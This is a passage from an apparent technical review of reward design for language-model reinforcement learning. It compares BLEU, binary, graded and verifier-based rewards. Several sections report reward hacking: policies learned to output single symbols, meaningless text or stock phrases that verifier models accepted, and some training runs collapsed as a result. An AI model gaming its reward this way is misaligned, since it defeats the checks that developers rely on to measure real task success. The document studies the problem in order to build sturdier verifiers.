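The strongest evidence for similarity rewards comes from Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions. They first checked how well BLEU predicts human preferences, using 889 comparisons with a clear winner from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. BLEU with five references written by strong models identified the winner 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

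They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or the 8B reward model as the reward. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate the same references. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following tests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
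| Imitation of references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU improved all three models and came close to the reward model on two of them. Comparison with the random reward shows that the gains did not come from the training procedure alone. BLEU also did little or no harm on creative tasks and long factual answers, where one would most expect it to. On creative tasks, the 7B model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model. Its long answers contained more accurate claims after training with BLEU than with the reward model on two sets of factual questions, and about as many on a third.

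Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models. The first judged the BLEU model's answer to be at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5% of cases and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU model's. The ratings don't show that the two models are equally good, but they do rule out the unreadable output that the early summarisers produced.

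This success depended partly on the quality of the references. With references from a very weak model, BLEU picked the human favourite only 60.9% of the time, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. The length of the references also mattered. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave 69.5%, compared with more than 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini's references averaged 4.5 times the length of the answers, while Claude's averaged 1.6 times. The more the references and answers differed in length, the less BLEU agreed with people (a correlation of −0.78).

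Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Random prompts also worked, but less well. They chose writing partly because BLEU had performed well on it when they compared fields. BLEU performed poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look completely different.

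The starting models also differed from those of Li and colleagues, which may matter more than any of the differences above. The Qwen models that Chang and colleagues trained had not yet been through instruction training, and Llama had received only a basic version of it. Some answers from such models ignore the instruction, ramble or use the wrong format, and an answer that follows the instruction will share more phrases with a good reference. Similarity then rises with quality, as the premise requires. The models that Li and colleagues used already followed instructions, so apart from wording, their answers differed less in ways a similarity score could detect. The official instruction-trained versions of all three models in the BLEU experiment still scored between 5.8 and 7.9 points higher than the BLEU-trained ones.

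Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to train the starting model and the official instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same references with the same measure, and see whether only the starting model improves. It is also unclear how the amount of training affects the result. Chang and colleagues made a single pass through 5,000 prompts and did not vary the amount of data, while the decline that Su and colleagues found with containment appeared only beyond 20,000 questions.

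## When rewards no longer tell answers apart

GRPO and RLOO learn only from differences in reward among a group of answers to the same question, so if all the answers earn 1, or all earn 0, every advantage is 0. The question then adds nothing to the update except through the KL penalty, if there is one, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. Even a perfect verifier produces such groups, but a rule that fails to recognize some correct answers often produces more.

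### How often a whole group gets the same reward

Suppose the verifier accepts each answer to a question with probability $p$, independently of the others. It accepts all $G$ answers with probability $p^G$ and rejects them all with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{no gradient}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this probability for groups of eight, first with a perfect verifier and then with a rule that accepts half of the correct answers and no wrong ones. The last column shows how many of that rule's rejections are mistakes.

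| Correct answers | Identical rewards, perfect verifier | Identical rewards, rule | Rule's rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.3% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 66.3% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 43.0% | 11.1% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 16.8% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 42.9% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 1.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 1.0% | 81.8% |

When 40% of the answers are correct, the false negatives raise the share of wasted groups from 1.7% to 16.8%. When more than two thirds are correct, the rule produces fewer groups with identical rewards than a perfect verifier would. This is no advantage, because most of the extra differences in reward are between correct answers that the rule accepts and correct answers that it rejects.

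An average success rate can hide many wasted groups. If the policy is right 5% of the time on half of the questions and 75% of the time on the rest, its average is also 40%, but even a perfect verifier gives every answer in a group the same reward in 38% of groups. False negatives can waste even more groups when they affect every correct answer to a question. If the rule recognises every correct answer on half of the questions and none on the others, about 51% of groups are wasted at a success rate of 40%.

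Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out that training leaves fewer useful questions. The policy learns to get the easy questions right every time and still earns no reward on the hardest, so fewer questions fall in between. In one of Verma's runs, the task was so hard for the model that the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps. In another, a 32-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 70% of its steps, and Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. The average reward can't distinguish these cases. Verma recommends recording the share of groups with identical rewards, split into all right and all wrong.

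### What a yes-or-no reward leaves out

A graded reward can still separate the answers when all of them fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, tested this on programs that come with a proof of correctness. The policy receives a specification, which states what the program must guarantee, and writes the code along with the annotations that a proof-checking program needs. The checker divides the proof into *obligations*, such as showing that a loop ends or that the result has a required property. The graded reward is based on the share of these that the policy's program meets:

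$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of obligations of type $c$, $e_c$ is the number that the checker reports as unproved, and $w_c$ is a weight. The counts $N_c$ are fixed in advance, so the policy can't raise its score by adding easy obligations. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, which puts it above any partial one. The policy loses 1 point for changing the specification and 3 for assuming what it was supposed to prove.

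Ma and colleagues compared this reward with a binary one that gives 1 for a complete, honest proof and 0 for anything else. The table shows the percentage of test programs that a 35-billion-parameter model completed. In the second task, the code was already written and only the proof annotations were missing.

| Training | Code and proof | Proof annotations only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.4 |
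| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2 | 60.9 |
| Binary reward | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Graded reward | 93.5 | 76.7 |

Their explanation is that a binary reward gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails, while the graded one can still rank the attempts. This is plausible but incomplete, because the untrained model completed about two thirds of the programs in both tasks, yet the graded reward was far ahead in only one. For the explanation to hold, that task must have had many more programs that the policy almost never completed. The graded reward also penalised cheating, which the binary reward scored the same as an honest failure, and this may account for part of the gap. Both rewards' figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test programs.

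A binary reward also ignores differences among the answers that pass. In *object localisation*, a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The usual score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. This is Jaccard overlap applied to areas instead of words. If the pass mark is 0.5, a box that scores 0.51 gets the same reward as a perfect one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained with such a threshold can do well at the threshold but poorly at higher levels of accuracy.

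The paper's main experiment on this task gave every method the graded score, so it compares ways of using a graded reward rather than graded rewards with binary ones. The paper's method, TailRL, gives extra weight to score levels that the policy rarely reaches. With 16 boxes per image, it outperformed GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

### When partial credit goes to the wrong things

A binary reward outperformed a graded one in a test on physics problems with diagrams. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,268 problems, sampling 16 answers to each. The binary reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference (within 1% for numbers). The graded reward added 0.1 for putting an answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.2 for a well-formed fraction, subtracted 0.25 for violating a conservation law, and capped the total at 1.

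| Test with open-ended answers | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench | 37.0 | 37.7 |

Each figure comes from one run of 60 steps. Yang repeated only the binary run, and on PhysReason the three results had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the gap there, the largest in the table, is also the least certain. The repeats differed by much less on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A, which makes those gaps more convincing.

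An example from the paper shows what the extra points can do. The correct answer is 19.6 newtons. Four of eight answers are right, and under the cap each earns 1. The other four earn different amounts, from which the group-relative advantages follow. (The paper prints slightly different advantages, which do not follow from its own rewards.)

| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
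|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four answers) | 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.59 |

The graded reward pushes down the answer 19.8, probably an arithmetic slip, more strongly than either answer of 42.0. It separates the wrong answers by their layout. In training, the extra terms changed the order of 14.3% of the answer pairs within a group, and 87% of those changes were between two wrong answers. Yang concludes that the policy was learning to format wrong answers well.

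Partial credit was also less necessary in the physics experiment because Yang filtered out questions that the policy always or never solved, about 22% of the total, which left fewer groups with identical rewards. In the proof experiment, each point of partial credit was for something the policy had to prove anyway. The results are therefore compatible, because partial credit helps when whole groups often fail and the credit measures progress on the task itself.

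None of these tasks involves free text. A proof checker can reliably check whether an obligation has been met, and two boxes that overlap almost completely are almost the same. Word overlap is a less reliable measure of whether two sentences agree, because sentences that share almost all their words can mean opposite things. Identical rewards cause the same problem in any subject, but the size of the gain from graded rewards does not carry over from these tasks to free text. For an essay or a diagnosis, the designer would need intermediate steps that a verifier can check as reliably as a proof checker checks obligations. A checklist of separate criteria is one attempt to provide them.

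The closest evidence from free text is Su and colleagues' exam-question experiment. Making the learned verifier's verdicts graded instead of binary raised accuracy by at most about four points, and the Jaccard reward lowered it.

### Small differences after normalisation

A similarity reward almost never gives eight different answers exactly the same score, so it avoids groups with no gradient. The spread of scores within a group determines the advantages, and the usual objection to similarity rewards is that their scores vary too little for the model to learn much. Li and colleagues suggested this after seeing the average ROUGE-L and BERTScore rewards hardly rise during training, but a flat average over many steps is weak evidence about the spread within one group.

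In GRPO, a narrow spread of rewards can give as strong a signal as a wide one. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23. Their mean is 0.215 and their standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 give the same advantages. The advantages depend on the order of the rewards and the relative size of the gaps between them. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the advantages unless the spread is about as small as the constant $\delta$.

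The real danger is that normalisation amplifies a poor ranking as readily as a good one. Suppose an answer's reward is the sum of a part that reflects its quality and an unrelated part that reflects its wording, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_w$ within the group. The correlation between the advantages and quality is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_w^2}}$$

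Early in training, when some answers are much better than others, $\sigma_q$ might be 0.04 and $\sigma_w$ 0.03, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If the policy improves until its answers are nearly equal in quality, $\sigma_q$ might fall to 0.01, and the correlation drops to 0.32. The advantages still have a standard deviation of 1, so the updates stay about as large, but they now mostly reflect differences in wording. A binary reward from a perfect verifier would stop producing updates once every answer was correct.

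Dropping the division by the standard deviation limits this problem. The four answers above would then have advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, so the question would affect training much less than one where the rewards range from 0.1 to 0.9. This reduces the influence of a bad ranking but doesn't correct it, because the order within the group stays the same.

If wording affects scores at random, the errors partly cancel over many questions, and the policy drifts without getting steadily worse. The errors add up if the measure consistently gives higher scores to answers with the same feature, such as a certain length or a stock phrase.

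### Losing the other good answers

The policy can also stop producing different answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that a binary reward has no unique best policy. A policy earns an average reward of 1 whether it always gives the same accepted answer or chooses among a hundred accepted answers.

Training nevertheless tends to favour the answer that is already more common. In the simplest model, each answer $i$ has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and its probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Following the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$ changes $\theta_i$ at a rate of $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$. For two accepted answers $a$ and $b$,

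$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(1 - \bar r)$$

If the policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 10%, the gap between them widens until the policy stops making mistakes, even though both answers earn the same reward.

A KL penalty should prevent this in principle. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and a starting model $a(y)$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

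All accepted answers get the same factor, so they keep their original proportions. Dymetman argues that real models usually can't match this ideal distribution exactly, and that a small $\beta$ then favours accuracy at the expense of variety. In a toy example, the starting model gives three accepted answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and two rejected ones 25% each. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

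This matches a pattern that Dymetman cites from several studies. Models trained with verifiable rewards more often answer a question correctly on the first attempt, but when allowed many attempts per question, they solve fewer questions, sometimes fewer than the same model before this training.

Graded rewards don't guarantee variety either. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to make programs run faster, with a reward of 0 for an incorrect program and otherwise a reward equal to the speed-up. Copying the original program therefore always earns a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. If the correct but no faster programs were copies, about one in 36 real attempts succeeded, and the successes would have needed an average speed-up of about 36-fold for attempts to match the reward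 from copying. Under GRPO and RLOO, the model soon produced mostly copies, with more than 98% of programs correct and an average reward just below 1. Under TailRL, it continued to produce riskier rewrites and reached an average reward of 2.92.

Rewarding similarity to a single reference answer may reduce variety even more than a binary reward does. Many answers can earn the top binary reward, but only the reference, or a text with the same score, earns the top similarity reward. As Dymetman notes, when a single answer has the highest reward, the only optimal policy is to always give that answer.

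In mathematics, a policy that loses variety mostly loses methods, since all correct solutions reach the same result. For stories, advice or choices between equally good treatments, it loses answers that users might have wanted. A user who asks for five ideas would notice the loss immediately, but a test that grades one answer per question wouldn't detect it, because a policy with one good answer gets the same score as a policy with twenty.

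The training signal also disappears faster as answers become less varied. Suppose a policy is right on 40% of questions but always gives the same answer to any one question. Every group then has identical rewards, compared with 1.7% of groups when each answer has an independent 40% chance of being right. The policy can't learn to answer the remaining 60% of questions because it never produces a different answer to them.

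### Why a decline needs something more

Lost signal alone would make improvement slow down and stop. It can't easily explain why accuracy on the multi-subject exam questions of Su and colleagues rose and then fell. If the untrained model's success rate of 15% had applied to every training question, even a perfect verifier would have given all four answers the same reward in 52% of the first groups of four. A rule that recognised 30% of the correct answers would have raised this to 83%. Learning would then have been slow from the start, but this doesn't account for a later fall in accuracy. The learned verifier also gave binary rewards in that experiment, and accuracy kept rising.

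The KL penalty alone probably does not explain the fall in accuracy. It still acts when all the answers in a group get the same reward, and it pulls the policy back towards the untrained model, whose accuracy is close to where these runs ended. But as the policy returns to its old mistakes on questions it had learned, its answers to them begin to get different rewards again, and training moves it away from the untrained model. The runs with the learned verifier also had the penalty, and their accuracy did not fall.

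A more promising explanation combines lost signal with false positives. Suppose that on half of the questions the policy can produce answers that the rule recognises, and the rule makes no mistakes. On the other half, the rule rejects every correct answer but accepts 2% of all answers because they are rambling wrong answers that happen to contain the reference. With groups of eight answers, 15% of the groups on these harder questions contain both accepted and rejected answers, and in all of them the update reinforces wrong answers.

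Early in training, when the rule accepts 40% of the answers on the easier half, 98% of the groups there have mixed rewards, and the accidents make up 13% of all mixed groups. Once the policy's success rate on the easier half reaches 99%, only 7.7% of its groups are mixed, and the accidents make up 66%. The rule's error rates haven't changed, but most of the remaining signal comes from its mistakes. For accuracy to fall, the accidents must also share something the policy can learn, such as rambling or listing alternatives. Otherwise the accidents push the policy in a different direction each time.

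These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the mix of groups in a run that declined. But if the mechanism is real, a common remedy for lost signal could make the decline worse. Some training methods, including the one Yang used, discard groups with identical rewards and draw new questions until the batch is full. This saves computing time when the verifier is reliable, but in the example it would fill two thirds of every late batch with groups in which answers are rewarded for accidental reasons.

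## Whether model-based verifiers remove the problem

A language model that compares the policy's answer with the reference can recognise a paraphrase and reject a list of guesses, so it looks like the natural replacement for a rule. Su and colleagues make this case most directly. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, they call the reliance on rules a fundamental bottleneck. The argument for replacing rules has four premises:

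1. Policies trained with rule-based rewards get worse on free-form questions as the training data grows.
2. The rule's errors cause this decline.
3. A language model that has the reference makes fewer errors than the rule.
4. The model's own errors do not become more common once a policy trains against it.

The first two premises rest mainly on the scaling series, which used one base model and gave the two verifiers different parts of the answer. But the last two premises matter more, and the case for a better verifier doesn't depend on explaining the decline. The learned verifier was already 4.6 points ahead with 20,000 multi-subject questions, before any decline began.

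### How the learned verifier works

Su and colleagues first used existing language models as verifiers. The policy reached 62.7% on the school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier and 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model, not far above the 57.2% it reached with the rule-based reward. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on every sampled answer takes a lot of compute, so they trained a small model to imitate the large one.

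They trained a policy on 20,000 questions from each of their two collections, sampling four answers to each question. The 72B model compared every answer with the reference, and its yes-or-no verdict was the reward. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 160,000 answers to predict the verdicts. They left these 40,000 questions out of the later experiments.

The policy was improving while it wrote these answers, so the examples range from weak to strong and include untidy formatting. Su and colleagues expected this variety to make the verifier more robust. But no person labelled the examples, so the small model also learned the large one's mistakes.

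The finished verifier receives the question, the reference $y^*$ and the last non-empty line of the answer, $y_T$. It outputs a verdict $c$, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, without writing any reasoning first. The binary reward is 1 if $c = 1$ and 0 if not. The *soft score* uses the probability $\pi_\phi$ that the verifier assigns to its verdict:

$$r_{\mathrm{soft}} = \begin{cases}\pi_\phi(1 \mid x, y^*, y_T) & \text{if } c = 1\\ 1 - \pi_\phi(0 \mid x, y^*, y_T) & \text{if } c = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

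If the probabilities of the two verdicts sum to one, the first two lines both give the probability of a match. The third line covers outputs that are not a verdict.

Suppose the verifier assigns a probability of 0.7 that an answer matches the reference. Su and colleagues define the binary verdict as a random draw from the verifier's probabilities, so the answer receives a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. This reward has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The soft score is always 0.7, so it gives the same average reward and only removes the noise of the draw. If the verifier instead always outputs the more likely verdict, the binary reward is 1, the same as for a certain match, while the soft score gives the doubtful match less. Su and colleagues attribute the soft score's gains to this kind of caution in ambiguous cases.

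The table shows the percentage of multi-subject test questions answered correctly after training on 30,000 questions.

| Algorithm | Rule (containment) | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft | 72B verifier, binary | 72B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 |

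The soft score produced similar gains with the 7B and 72B verifiers under both REINFORCE and RLOO, which makes it less likely that the 7B verifier's gains came from variation between runs. Under REINFORCE++, the soft score made no real difference with the 7B verifier and lowered results by 1.5 points with the 72B one, so the benefit seems to depend on the algorithm. In mathematics, results with the two kinds of score never differed by more than 0.8 points, probably because the verifier was nearly certain of most verdicts.

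Replacing the rule with a language model's verdicts had a more consistent effect than softening the score. All twelve policies trained on those verdicts beat the rule-trained policy that used the same algorithm, though the shared grader may inflate their lead. The six runs with the 7B verifier averaged 29.1%, about the same as the 29.2% average with the model it imitates.

### Accuracy on a fixed set of answers

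In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often verifiers judge existing answers correctly. They collected answers from 19 language models to questions from 24 benchmarks and trained models of several sizes to output "correct" or "incorrect". GPT-4o labelled every test answer twice, and then human annotators labelled them all. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for three verifiers.

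| Question type | Math-Verify (rule) | GPT-4o | xVerify, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 53.8 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| Mathematics | 86.7 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| Short answer | 71.9 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Classification | 29.7 | 97.4 | 99.6 |
| All | 65.9 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker whose recall Huang and colleagues measured, was built for mathematics, so the overall figure is a little unfair to it. The relevant figure for free text is the gap of about 26 points on short answers, which are mostly names, dates and brief phrases. The test doesn't show how well xVerify would judge a paragraph of legal reasoning.

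A language model can make more errors than a rule when checking answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on mathematics problems in which one model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, while a rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. That makes $J$, the share of the learning signal that remains after random errors, about 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the rule. Models trained to give marks out of ten can be even worse. One of them, JudgeLM-7B, judged only 45.9% of the answers correctly in the test by Chen and colleagues.

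In training runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those at 92% or above improved it. The third premise therefore holds for a model trained to verify answers, at least short ones, but fails for many general-purpose judges.

Even a much more accurate verifier may add little in training. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. If the training questions were mathematical, the relevant accuracy gap was less than ten points, not the 31 points in the bottom row. Policies in the same work also learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, so it accepted some correct answers it would otherwise have rejected. Accuracy measured on a fixed set of answers can't reflect this change.

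### When a policy trains against the verifier

Policies also adapt to a model-based verifier, and this can make its errors far more common. Suppose a verifier accepts 98% of correct answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones, but also accepts 90% of answers that are almost empty. If one answer in a thousand is almost empty, a test on a thousand answers will barely reveal the flaw. A policy that is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 0.40. An almost empty answer gets an average of 0.90. Each time the policy writes one, it therefore gets an advantage of about +0.5 on average, and training makes such answers more common. Once the policy writes only almost empty answers, the same unchanged verifier accepts 90% of its wrong answers.

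Huang and colleagues saw this kind of *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the general-purpose model that had worked well in their hybrid verifier, to judge answers. The fine-tuned version was at least as good on every static measure. On answers that the rule had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that both versions accept about 4% of the wrong answers in this group.

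When the fine-tuned verifier was used in training, average accuracy on six mathematics tests peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the version without fine-tuning and 55.0% for the rule alone. Around step 450, the training reward jumped while the reward that GPT-4o would have given the same policy fell steeply, and training then collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. Huang and colleagues also found reward hacking on a second mathematics dataset and on general-science questions.

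They then tested verifiers directly with 13 types of empty, meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 mathematics problems. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate among six representative types. Precision and recall are for ordinary answers that the rule had rejected.

| Verifier | Writes reasoning first | Precision | Recall | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | yes | 68% | 49% | 25.5% |
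| The same model, fine-tuned | yes | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| Verifier from *General-Reasoner* | yes | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | no | 79% | 62% | 0.4% |
| xVerify, 3B | no | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |

The *General-Reasoner* verifier and the larger xVerify are about equally precise on ordinary answers, and the *General-Reasoner* verifier has better recall. However, it can accept meaningless answers as correct more than a quarter of the time, while xVerify almost never does. Testing accuracy on ordinary answers does not reveal this difference.

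Huang and colleagues explain this by how the verifiers reach a verdict. A *generative* verifier writes out its reasoning first, and a misleading phrase in an answer can steer that reasoning. A *discriminative* verifier outputs the verdict directly, so it has no reasoning to steer. Huang and colleagues also suggest that training only on right and wrong verdicts teaches a model to ignore surface features. A discriminative verifier is faster as well. In timings by Chen and colleagues, a 7B xVerify model took 67 seconds on average to judge 200 answers, compared with 881 seconds for a judge of the same size that writes feedback before its score.

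The training data may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify on answers from 15 models and applied more than a thousand transformation patterns to the sentences that state the final answer. A generative verifier with equally varied training might also be hard to fool. The term "generative" can mislead, however. Su and colleagues use it for their verifier because it is a language model that outputs words, but it gives its verdict without reasoning, so it is discriminative in Huang and colleagues' sense.

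Huang and colleagues trained a policy against the 3B version of xVerify to see whether the verifier's resistance would last. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose to 21.7% and did not fall later, while the policy trained with the rule-based reward reached 15.3%.

A single stable run is limited evidence, because whether a policy discovers an exploitable error depends partly on luck. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that ran the same training ten times against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted, and the habit was established within about 170 steps. At that rate, a single run has an even chance of looking safe. In another case they cite, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase with no answer after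 it.

Luck may also explain why the general-purpose model in the table's first row caused no trouble in training, although it often accepts meaningless answers as correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. If so, a verifier that is safe with one policy might fail with a stronger one.

Larger judges are not reliably safer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and stock phrases fooled Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues put the average for Qwen2.5-72B at 1.2%. The two studies used different attacks and probably different judge instructions, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model, and a low rate shows only that the tested attacks rarely worked.

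Developers can retrain a judge on the tricks they find. In the ten-run experiment and a similar one, retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search then found other short strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. It is unknown whether a policy would find those strings in a longer run.

None of this shows that Su and colleagues' verifier failed. Accuracy with it was still rising at 100,000 multi-subject questions, and several features may have protected it. It gives a direct verdict, its prompt tells it to reject unclear or incomplete answers, it was trained on answers from a policy that was itself being trained, and a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. But the verifier imitates the same model that graded the test, so bad answers that both accepted would have raised the measured accuracy. The fourth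 premise is false as a general claim about model-based verifiers. It may be true of a particular verifier, for a particular policy and length of training, but accuracy on a fixed test can't establish that.

### The case for keeping rules

Those who keep rules for reasoning tasks can concede that the rules are inaccurate. They argue that a rule gives the policy nothing to exploit if its only mistake is rejecting correct answers. StudyBench accepts a recall below 30% for this reason.

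Guo and colleagues warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. They also cite the exploitation they had already seen and the resources needed to retrain a reward model. Unlike a reward model, a rule doesn't need retraining, and it scores the same answer the same way throughout training.

The same developers did use model-based judgements in the later stages of DeepSeek-R1, but in ways that left the policy little opportunity to exploit them. After a first round of reinforcement learning, they sampled answers from the model and kept about 600,000 correct ones as examples for it to imitate. For some questions that no rule could check, another of their models, DeepSeek-V3, compared the answers with the reference. A mistake at this stage puts a bad example into the data but does not start a feedback loop, because the policy isn't being updated on the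 judge's decisions while it writes the answers.

The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. It kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and used reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests. Guo and colleagues added the general requests only for the last 400 steps because they found that longer training on model-based rewards may lead to reward hacking. The final round raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests graded by GPT-4, from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of that gain may come from similarity between the reward and the test, since the helpfulness model was trained on preferences that DeepSeek-V3 gave when prompted in ArenaHard's format.

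Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek want long reinforcement learning runs only where a reliable check exists. They think such a check is difficult to build for writing, and they leave large-scale training on writing as an open problem. This position is narrower than a general preference for rules. It doesn't support using containment or word overlap to reward free text, because those rules accept wrong answers that a policy can learn to write.

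Rules for mathematics can have exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A verifier that compares an answer with a reference also has an easier task than a reward model that must judge quality without one, so the verifier may be less risky than experience with reward models suggests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that replacing a rule with a judge exchanges a harmless error for a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives.

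### Rule first, model on rejections

The hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues tested runs the language model only on answers that the rule rejects. The model can therefore restore a reward that the rule withheld, but it can't withdraw one that the rule gave.

Let $m^-$ and $m^+$ be the model's false negative and false positive rates on the answers that the rule rejects. With $\rho^-$ and $\rho^+$ for the rule, as before, the rates for the hybrid are

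$$\rho^-_{\mathrm{hybrid}} = \rho^- m^-, \qquad \rho^+_{\mathrm{hybrid}} = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+)\,m^+$$

The false negative rates multiply, because a correct answer has to fail both checks to lose its reward. Suppose a rule accepts 47% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the model then accepts 80% of the correct answers the rule rejected and 2% of the wrong ones. The hybrid misses 0.53 × 0.2, or about 11%, of the correct answers. Its false positive rate is 2%, and $J$ rises from 0.47 for the rule alone to 0.87.

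Huang and colleagues found that their hybrid verifier raised recall on mathematics by about three points over the rule-based verifier, with precision still above 98%. It could also outperform the model alone, because small models sometimes reason too long about a simple comparison and reject a matching answer.

Applying a rule before the model protects correct answers from the model's mistakes, but a wrong answer also needs to pass only one of the two checks. If the policy finds a meaningless string that the model always accepts, it gets the reward even though the rule rejects the string. The fine-tuned verifier that collapsed at around step 450 was part of a hybrid of this kind.

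Running the rule first also assumes that the answers it accepts are almost always correct. This is reasonable for a mathematics checker, but not for the containment rule in the exam-question experiment. An answer that lists five diseases, including the correct one, would pass the first check and earn the reward without reaching the model, which might have rejected it. For free text, the first check would have to be stricter, such as exact match on a short final answer.

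A stricter rule rejects more answers and leaves them to the model, so the hybrid saves the least computing on tasks where the rule misses the most correct answers. If a policy is right on 60% of mathematics problems and the rule's recall is 94%, the model has to judge 44% of the answers. If the policy is right on 30% of free-text questions and the rule's recall is 47%, the model has to judge 86%.

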